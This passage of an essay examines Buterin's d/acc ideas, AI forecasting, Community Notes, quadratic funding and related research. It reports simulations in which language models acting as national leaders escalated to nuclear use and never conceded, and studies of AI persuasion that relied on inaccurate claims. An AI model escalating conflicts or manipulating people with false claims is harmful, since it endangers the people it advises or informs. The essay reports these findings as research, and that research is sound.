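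These cases don't refute him, since he says only that free government does better where defense is easy. A more serious problem is that a defense can protect a ruler as well as a citizen. A medieval castle made defense much easier, and the lord inside could defy a distant king while taxing the peasants outside. Buterin acknowledges this in *d/acc*, where he asks for defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia and unlike that of feudal lords and their castles. He also wrote in *My techno-optimism* that the absence of a faraway power can leave local strongmen room to steal and oppress.

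So the political benefit depends on who holds the defense. The Swiss mountains protect Switzerland from its neighbors, but they don't protect a Swiss citizen in a dispute with the authorities, and the country also requires men to do military or civilian service. An encrypted phone or an air filter, by contrast, protects an individual. Buterin's evidence from geography is about whole peoples, while many of the technologies he recommends are for individuals, and he doesn't provide evidence that what holds for one also holds for the other.

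### Which technologies count as defensive

Buterin concedes that some technologies will be hard to classify, and that a technology's role may change over time. He compares "defense" with "freedom". People disagree about whether taxes that pay for social insurance reduce freedom or increase it, but most don't give up on the idea of freedom. He treats the unclear cases as a chance to understand the principle better.

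Nielsen (2023) sees a larger problem in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. He thinks most technologies are in some sense dual use, meaning that people can use them both to protect and to harm. He often finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but even this is difficult with information, because people who spread conspiracy theories often sincerely believe they are helping.

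Buterin's reply is adequate for air filters, which are very hard to turn against anyone, but less so for AI, where the same model can be used for attack and defense. In the autumn of 2026 he backed a decision by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he argued that restricting what people can do with a model is much less serious than restricting who can use it. That preference is sensible for someone who fears a world of first- and second-class users. But a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner fix it or an intruder exploit it, so someone at the company has to decide what counts as offense, and that decision affects everyone who uses the model.

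### Whether AI favors the other side

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed a forerunner of cryptocurrency, raised a deeper objection. He liked the essay but worried that AI may inherently work against defense in at least one area, and against decentralization and democracy. If so, people who push the other way may be too weak to offset this.

The area he had in mind is manipulation, which an AI can learn by trying many messages and keeping those that get the desired response. Defending against it seems much harder, because the defending AI has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion and has no equally simple measure of success. As for decentralization, Dai expects advanced AI to make coordination easier. Large companies waste a lot of effort because employees misunderstand each other or want different things. Copies of a single AI would have less of this problem, so one system could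 profitably take over a much larger part of the economy.

Dai also expects AI to speed up science and technology more than philosophy. Researchers can train AI on problems whose answers they can check, but they have no comparable way to check answers about how people should live. Society might then get new inventions faster than it learns to handle the ethical and social problems they cause.

Buterin largely agrees about decentralization among AI systems. He doubts that many competing AIs would keep each other in check for long, since many markets turn out to be natural monopolies. He explained part of the reason to 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, so systems with capabilities of 10 and 9 will later have 100 and 90. But if a system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, the follower will have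 reached only about 47 when the leader reaches 100. Buterin's preferred solution is to develop AI as a tool under close human direction and eventually merge it with human minds through brain-computer interfaces, though he admits that the later stages of this plan get weird.

Buterin is more confident about defense, at least for computers. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports his September 2026 statement that cybersecurity naturally favors defense once people organize properly. He reasoned that if AI can prove very hard mathematical theorems, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure. But "secure" is hard to define, and a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.

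This is a fairly good answer for software, where another program can check a proof. It doesn't help with manipulation, because nobody knows how to write "this message is honest" as a theorem. Dai's point about checkable answers also applies to the catch Buterin mentions. An AI can verify that a program meets its definition of security, but it still takes judgment to decide whether the definition covers everything the users care about.

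### The people who make the tools

Nielsen has a different worry about power. He thinks technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. He can in principle modify his own open-source browser, but in practice he has to accept it as it is, and most people lack both the skill and the time to modify such software.

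When a pocket tester beeps in Buterin's story of a 2042 pandemic, its owner trusts whoever wrote the latest update. An error in the update could send a healthy city home, or tell infected people that they are safe. In the story, other AI assistants check proofs that the privacy technology works, and they could presumably do the same for the testers. Nielsen allows that a very capable AI might let ordinary people rewrite their own software, but he expects the gain to be limited because saying exactly what one wants is a rare skill. Having a thousand independent experts who can inspect the code is still much better than having one company keep it secret, but most users would still have to choose whom to trust.

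Nielsen also doubts Buterin's evidence that people reject a trusted center. In nine online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly on it. He notes that people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so their answers are unsurprising. Buterin thought that consistent results across three platforms made up for the small size of the polls, but consistency cannot correct for an audience that leans the same way on all three.

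Nielsen worries mainly about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the hardest problem of how to avoid discovering them.

### Buterin's views in 2025 and 2026

The four premises have changed little since 2023. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepted that his first essay said too little about slowing dangerous technology if powerful AI arrives within a few years, and he considered liability rules and an emergency pause in large-scale computing. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him in February 2026 still wanting to choose a direction rather than pursue "undifferentiated acceleration". The same month, ForkLog's *Buterin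 Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* covered his objection to increasing the distance between AI systems and human feedback, which fits his earlier preference for AI that works as a tool.

Buterin has become more openly worried about cryptography, on which much of his cyber field depends. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports his concern that advances in AI could weaken the systems that protect digital assets and encrypted messages. *AI #197*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reports that in December 2026, after new cryptographic advances, the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. These concerns qualify the optimism Buterin expressed in September. A proof that a program is secure usually assumes that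 its encryption is hard to break, and does not help if that assumption is false.

His most direct defense of the third premise came in November 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is effectively the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also reports his argument that several companies following this plan would end up racing each other.

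He proposes distributing defensive AI tools widely and, separately, splitting a model's weights (its trained parameters) physically across several jurisdictions so that no single organization can easily control them all. Unlike a filter that any household can buy, the split weights would depend on institutions in different countries to check one another. This would still spread power, but most people would depend on those institutions.

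Buterin's views appear to have changed most clearly on slowing AI down. In 2023 he wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing, and in 2025 he was willing to consider an emergency pause. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he considered slowing AI down hopeless. If that summary is fair, d/acc now depends even more on building the defenses in time.

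## Better judgment for leaders or for the public

People can build defenses in time only if somebody sees the danger early, so both models include tools for better judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed theirs for political leaders and military commanders, while Buterin's information defense is for anyone who reads the news. Leaders already have analysts and secret reports, so the main uncertainty is whether one more good source would change their decisions. Members of the public often distrust each other's sources, so a tool for them has to earn the trust of people who disagree.

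### When a forecast changes a decision

Suppose opening extra hospital wards costs $2 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if an outbreak arrives. The wards are worth opening if the chance of an outbreak is above 10%. A forecast that raises the health minister's estimate from 5% to 15% therefore changes the decision, but one that raises it from 15% to 30% doesn't, however accurate it is.

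From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies tested whether officials would use better forecasts by running a prediction market on their classified network, where employees traded points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those in analysts' reports. That is like giving a 71% chance instead of 60% to something that then happens. On average, reading the reports did not make readers' own estimates more accurate.

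The comparison is open to dispute because analysts often write words like "likely", which somebody has to turn into numbers before they can be compared with market prices. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* also points out that analysts are far more accountable for what they write than traders are, which makes any difference in accuracy hard to explain.

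Even if the market was better, it had almost no influence. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates ever cited it. No office wanted responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it, whose leaders thought running a finished system was not their job. The funding ran out in 2020.

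The same research agency paid for a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave extra weight to the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters. The tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the market's. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include those forecasts in a finished report.

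Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to turn such experiments into permanent programs, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. For example, experts may lose status to a crowd, and analysts fear blame for a number that later looks wrong. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and ignorance of the tools' accuracy came up in 48%. Difficulty using or understanding the tools came up in only 8%. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and almost everyone in it already had some connection with forecasting projects.

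They are still discouraging for anyone who expects better AI to solve the problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* suggests that AI forecasters may persuade decision-makers more easily because they can explain their reasoning. But few of the interviewees noticed a lack of explanation as an obstacle, and if they are right, an analyst who gains nothing from citing a crowd's forecast will also gain nothing from citing an AI's.

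Some officials did use the tournament's methods. The State Department's bureau for international narcotics asked for forecasts to help it decide how much to spend on tools for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, studied this case and concluded that forecasts have the most impact when they differ from what the office already believes and when the office has a method for using them to make a decision. The bureau had a budget to set, but no particular official was waiting for the intelligence market's probabilities. Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts the American failures with a more successful program in the United Kingdom, so governments don't inevitably ignore forecasts. But the United States was slow to learn from its own experience, and *Collaborative Intelligence*, a later memo from the Federation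 of American Scientists, was still urging an incoming administration to resume the work.

### The forecasts that policy needs

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be significant.

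Most of these questions are about whether something will happen. A minister more often needs to know how an action would change the odds, for example whether sending troops to a border would make an invasion less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. The models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

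Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister about cause and effect. For example, more people will probably die of a virus in a month when the government closes schools than in a month when it leaves them open, because governments close schools when an outbreak is already bad. A minister who read that forecast as advice would keep the schools open. To separate the effect of a choice from the reasons for it, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike in everything else. The institute is testing whether AI can do this in Freeciv, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a real epidemic.

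Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A government that used forecasts to estimate how long it has to prepare for a dangerous capability would therefore be relying on them in one of their weakest areas.

### Language models in simulated crises

Hendrycks and colleagues envisioned advisory systems that would make rash escalation less common. Several research groups have tested language models in simulated crises, and the results so far give little reason to expect restraint.

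In one of these tests, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

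Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

The models also misperceived their opponents in a crisis, the kind of mistake that the 2021 agenda aimed to correct with machine learning. Their predictions were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 was mostly cautious. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time, but its opponents kept treating its earlier restraint as weakness. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. An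 accurate record of the opponent's past behavior helped cause the misperception.

Payne's models acted as leaders, though, and a game that always produces a winner may reward aggression more than a real crisis does. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an adviser. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models recommended one of a few options in each. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

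In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. A newer version of Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Models used nuclear weapons in a much larger share of Payne's games, but those games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the models many chances to do so. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 26% of games, still far below what Payne found. The rest of the gap could come from facing an opponent who also escalates, from the scenarios or from differences between the models.

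Inconsistency may matter more to an official than the average. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on about a third of the prompts at least two of the five differed from the most common answer. An official who asks once cannot know whether asking again would produce the same advice. In otherwise identical scenarios, seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark does not show whether this reflects sound strategy or a stereotype.

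Jensen and colleagues recommend that people who evaluate models repeat each question and shuffle the options. A ministry could do the same with its own adviser and show the minister the full range of answers. This would show when the model has no settled recommendation, but it would not help if every answer were wrong in the same way. In earlier research, models' responses in a simulated conflict between the United States and China could be more aggressive than those of national security experts, which gives some reason to worry about such shared errors.

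### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, which Buterin praised, relies on users' judgment. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. If X instead published the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, the larger political camp would decide which notes appeared.

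For each rater u and note n, the algorithm predicts a rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this particular rater is. The last term, f_u × f_n, accounts for shared viewpoint. It is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. i_n is the note's own helpfulness after accounting for these factors, and it determines whether the note is published. In the original version, described by Wojcik and colleagues (2022) in *Birdwatch*, a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

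Suppose μ is 0.1, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and they fall into two camps, at f_u = +1 and f_u = −1.

| Note | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating, camp at +1 | Predicted rating, camp at −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | Shown |
| B | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.10 | −0.70 | Needs more ratings |

Both camps find note A fairly helpful. One camp loves note B and the other hates it. Suppose 90% of the raters belong to the camp at +1. The average predicted rating is then 0.92 for note B and 0.63 for note A, but the algorithm still shows A and withholds B.

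According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the software infers viewpoints from the votes alone, without being told who is on the left or the right, by finding whatever best explains why people rate differently. The fitting process also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the i terms as for the f terms. The model therefore explains votes by viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high i_n only if its support is hard to explain that way.

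The single scale of viewpoints is a simplification. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one scale to avoid finding false patterns in limited data, and expects to add more as the data grows. Until then, the formula may be worse at recognizing disputes that don't follow the main political divide. Raters could also cheat by coordinating their votes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists safeguards that X has added, including one that detects groups of people who rate together.

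Agreement between the two camps also doesn't make a note true. Both may like a false note, and a true note can fail because it offends one of them. *Community Notes* (2025) reports early evidence that notes rated as helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But the method is weakest on questions where one camp is firmly convinced of something false, and those are the questions where the public most needs help.

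Volunteers and X share the building, operating and deciding in Community Notes. Volunteers write and rate the notes, but X wrote the formula and can change it. X has also published the code and the ratings, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions. This is a check on the company that users of a secret blocklist don't have, although it only lets outsiders discover a bad decision, not reverse it.

### Whether the notes arrive in time

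A note seems to slow the spread of the post it appears under. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduces the further growth in reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and by 41.8% on left-leaning ones. But findings on the overall effect conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later study by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

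Delay might explain part of the contradiction, because a note has to collect ratings before anyone else sees it. Suppose a post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and a note halves the reposts still to come. If the note appears after 2,000 reposts, it prevents 4,000, or 40% of the total. If it appears after 8,000, it prevents only 1,000, or 10%. The note is equally persuasive in both cases, but in the second, most of the audience has already seen the post without it.

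Most notes are never published. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI note writer on X and found that 13.07% of its notes reached the status needed for publication, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved. Some unpublished notes deserve to stay hidden, but others may have had too few ratings.

AI has helped with the shortage of notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with helping to increase the number of helpful notes shown on X by 86.0%. Most of the AI writers' helpful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed a note. Since February 2026, X has also used its AI model, Grok, to draft notes that contributors then improve with ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

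People still decide which notes appear, but they are volunteers with limited time, and AI can write notes much faster than they can rate them. X tries to save their time by directing them to the notes most likely to succeed. AI writers trained on the ratings might learn to write accurate notes, but they might also learn to write notes that merely sound fair to both camps. Only the raters could notice the difference, and they may not have time to check the sources.

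### Prices that anyone can read

Prediction markets bring the public closer to the better judgment that the 2021 agenda recommended for leaders. Newspapers, opposition parties and ministers can all see the price on a public market, so a government has less of an advantage when it keeps good forecasts to itself.

The market price is also hard to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined ForecastBench questions that came with a market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none had reliably done better than the price they were given, once he allowed for luck across so many tests. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading AI models predict all 104 matches of the tournament, and none was more accurate than the betting market. A few traders do much better, at least for a while. Hindustan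 Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, so some prices must have been wrong. But for a reader without such a system, the market price is an excellent free forecast.

The main limitation is the choice of questions, because the public can get better forecasts of sports results than of the effects of government policy. Prediction markets became a multibillion-dollar industry in 2026, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), but much of the money goes into sport. A Pew headline cited in *ForecastGym* (2026) attributes a doubling of trading volume between May and July 2026 largely to sports. Markets also offer few of the conditional questions that policy depends on, such as what would happen if a government closed the schools. These questions attract fewer customers, and the operator has to refund the bets if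 the condition is never met.

### Which audience is easier to mislead

AI that informs people can also be used to manipulate them, and Wei Dai worried that defending against this would be much harder than attacking. Recent evidence supports part of his worry. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

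The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and offered cash bonuses for success. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. AI moved people by 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers competed to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

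AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the team limited AI to human speed and length, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. This weakens the case for any defense that relies on listeners to spot falsehoods during a conversation.

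The participants were online volunteers, so the experiments do not show how a minister would react. A minister has staff who can check claims, and is much harder for an outsider to reach. But a minister who works through a problem with an AI adviser is having a long text conversation, which is where AI did best. Expertise might not help much, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

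AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the team contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about an election a year away, but less so about an order to mobilize, which a leader might give the same afternoon. To mislead the public for long, an attacker would have to keep reaching many people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce outside a paid study. The company behind a popular chatbot is an exception, because it already has the audience and could tilt millions of conversations in the same direction.

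The public is probably easier to reach, but a leader is the better target for anyone who can tamper with the AI adviser, because only one person has to believe it, and only for a short time. A ministry could defend against this by copying Community Notes, where each note is short, everyone sees the same text, and people from opposing camps judge it before the public reads it. The AI adviser could be restricted to brief written memos, which officials from rival departments would check before the minister saw them. This review would take longer than a private conversation, and in a crisis the minister would be tempted to skip it.

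## Which protections many can provide and which need one provider

Community Notes needs thousands of volunteers, but a minister might need only one good adviser. Air filters, software updates and vaccines also differ in how many people have to contribute before anyone is safe. The number of contributors needed is a better guide to who should provide a protection than a general preference for central or decentralized institutions.

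Most protections are at least partly public goods, meaning that they benefit people who did not contribute to them. This tempts people to free ride, or leave the work to others. The strength of the temptation depends on how contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared the usual case, in which contributions add up, with cases in which only the smallest or only the largest counts. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) applied the same three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on its height at the lowest point. If a city has several walls, its protection may depend only on the highest.

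### When every contribution adds up

Suppose 1,000 buildings each account for an equal share of a virus's spread in a city, and filters cut transmission inside a building by 70%. Each building that installs them cuts citywide transmission by 0.07% of its original level. If every owner installs them, transmission falls by 70%, and if 100 owners don't, it still falls by 63%. The city can therefore tolerate some refusals, and owners can buy different filters.

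This calculation assumes that the buildings are equally important and that their effects are independent. In practice, someone who avoids infection at the office may catch the virus at home, and a crowded school matters more than a warehouse. A city with a limited budget should subsidize the school first.

The main problem is free riding. Suppose several companies share a computer system, and an hour of maintenance costs $100. The first hour is worth $500 to each company, and each further hour is worth half as much as the one before. A company would pay for the third hour, which is worth $125 to it, but not for a fourth, worth $62.50. Ten companies sharing the system would be best off with six hours in total, and 100 companies would be best off with nine. If each company considers only its own benefit, the system will get three hours in total in both cases.

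Varian proved the general version of this result. He also found that when users differ, the user with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, even if another user could do it more cheaply.

Free riding on air filters is less extreme because the owner keeps part of the benefit. Suppose an office's filters cost $1,000 a year, save the owner $700 in sick days and save the rest of the city $800. The owner won't buy them alone, but a subsidy of slightly more than $300 a year would make them worthwhile. A building code could instead require the owner to install them and pay the full cost. Many people can therefore provide this protection, but a central institution may have to subsidize or require it.

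### When the weakest part decides

Suppose 1,000 machines are linked, and an intruder who gets into one can reach the rest, so a single unpatched machine exposes all of them, however secure the others are. If each machine has a 99% chance of having the latest patch, the chance that all of them have it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. At 99.9% per machine, the chance rises to about 37%, and at 99.99% it is about 90%.

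These figures assume that each machine's update succeeds or fails independently, but updates often succeed or fail together. If one administrator updates all the machines at once, and the update works 99% of the time, the chance that every machine has the patch is also 99%. A single provider is very valuable here, although its mistakes affect every machine.

People have less reason to free ride when the smallest effort decides the outcome, because anyone who does less than the others also lowers their own protection. Hirshleifer found that this considerably reduces the usual shortage of public goods. He thought it explained why people are often unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the theory's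 predictions, including that people free ride least when the smallest contribution counts and most when the largest does.

Good incentives don't help people who lack the resources to do the work, though. In Varian's model, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines everyone's reliability. Adding members tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. A group can also get stuck at a low level of effort because nobody gains from doing more than the others.

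A common standard helps with the second problem because everyone then knows what to expect from the others. Subsidies for the first problem should go to the weakest participants. A bank that shares a network with a small clinic might gain more from paying for the clinic's updates than from adding to its own defenses.

Engineers can sometimes change the problem by isolating groups of machines from each other. Suppose they divide the 1,000 machines into 100 isolated groups of ten. If each machine has a 99% chance of being patched, each group has about a 90% chance of being fully patched, so on average about 90 groups are safe. A missing patch now endangers ten machines instead of 1,000. Total protection is again roughly the sum of each group's protection, which makes it much easier to leave to separate owners.

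### When one success is enough

In vaccine research, one team's success can be enough. If ten independent teams each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one vaccine is about 89%.

The teams' chances of success are probably not independent, because they read the same research. Suppose they all use one approach, which has a 50% chance of being sound, and each team has a 40% chance of success if it is. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one vaccine falls to about 50%. If five teams use this approach and five use an unrelated one with the same odds, the chance is 71%. A funder should consider how different the teams' ideas are, as well as the number of teams. A standard that pushes all the teams toward the same approach would do harm, but a common way of testing would make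 their results easier to compare.

In Varian's model, only one party should contribute when protection depends on the single best effort, because he assumes that effort produces a predictable result. Research is uncertain, so some duplication is useful. Suppose a vaccine would be worth $10 billion and each team costs $500 million. Another team is worth funding if it raises the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. If each team independently has a 20% chance of success, the seventh adds 5.2 points and the eighth adds 4.2, so seven teams are worth funding.

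Getting anyone to fund them is harder. A country that contributes nothing may still be able to use the vaccine, so each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. Hirshleifer found that this kind of rule makes the shortage of public goods worse. A large funder, or a coalition that acts as one, has a clear advantage.

Many protections combine these cases. Only one team has to discover a vaccine, but each vaccinated person helps protect everyone else. One good programmer can fix a software flaw, but linked machines are safe only when every owner installs the fix. Such protections may need one large funder for the invention and many people to use it.

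### Paying without a central planner

In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that decentralized protection especially needs outside funding, because avoiding central points of control rules out many of the usual ways to make money. He takes seriously the objections that governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning and that funders tend to favor insiders and whatever sounds good.

Quadratic funding is his best-known attempt to avoid central planning. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project should receive

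F = (Σ√c)²

where c is each person's gift. A sponsor pays the difference between F and the sum of the gifts. In each row below, donors give $100 in total.

| Gifts | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 of $25 | $400 | $300 |
| 25 of $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula rewards broad support because free riding is worst when many people each benefit a little. With ordinary donations, a selfish donor stops giving when another dollar would bring her less than a dollar of benefit, however much it would help others. Under quadratic funding, one more dollar from her raises the project's funding by about the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, divided by the square root of her own. With 100 equal donors, that is $100, so she keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only one cent to her. If all 100 stop there,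 the last dollar of funding is worth a cent to each of them, or a dollar in total, which is what it cost.

This result requires a sponsor with unlimited money. For a limited budget, Buterin and colleagues suggest paying each project α times the quadratic amount plus (1 − α) times the sum of its gifts. If α is 0.1, a project that receives 100 gifts of $1 gets $1,090 instead of $10,000. Donors decide where the money goes, but most of it must still come from a government or a wealthy sponsor.

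The proof also assumes that donors are distinct people who act separately. With α at 0.1, one person posing as 20 donors of $1 each would turn $20 into at least $40, so the system cannot work without reliable identity checks. Donors can also collude, although each has a reason to cheat the others. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a project they own together and divide the proceeds. The quadratic part alone pays each of them $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, ending up $801 better off.

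Close friends, however, might not cheat each other. Buterin and colleagues point out the paradox that quadratic funding is meant to encourage communities but relies on donors not already having strong ties.

### Popularity and its remedies

Gitcoin, a grants program, has used quadratic funding for years. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds there. Six said the formula gave too much to the most popular projects. Part of the reason is that donors give on behalf of people they care about, so the formula counts some benefits more than once. Each round has a fixed pool of matching money, so the excess leaves less for other projects. One manager thought popularity corrects itself, because a heavily promoted project that delivers nothing loses support after a round or two.

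Miller and colleagues designed a formula that sorts donors into overlapping groups and increases the subsidy only when people from different groups support the same project. Community Notes uses a similar principle. Of 38 rounds after late 2023, 32 used the new formula, either alone or mixed with the old one. All eight managers thought it distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

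It can also penalize good judgment. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so the formula groups them by the projects they support. As a result, people who independently reach the same conclusions can look like a clique and lose influence.

In spring 2026, organizers used a version of this formula to fund computer security. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 donors helped divide a matching pool of 637.4 ETH, Ethereum's currency, among 134 projects. Recognized security experts received four times the normal weight, and no project could take more than 5% of the pool. Donors influenced how the pool was divided, but a single sponsor supplied about 78% of it.

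Varian's model suggests that others would contribute less once they knew about such a large gift. But a trading firm added $200,000 after donations had closed. Sponsors get publicity for their gifts, which may explain why they don't all free ride.

EtherWorld was a media partner of one of the organizers, and its figures describe donations, not attacks prevented. The field as a whole has the same gap. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, estimates that Ethereum's funding systems have distributed over $150 million and lists measuring the results among the problems still to solve.

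### Deep funding and its jurors

Buterin also criticizes quadratic funding for neglecting background software that ordinary donors never see. In his alternative, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. AI models compete to predict the answers for comparisons that jurors don't have time to make. The models that best match the jurors' answers determine how the money is divided.

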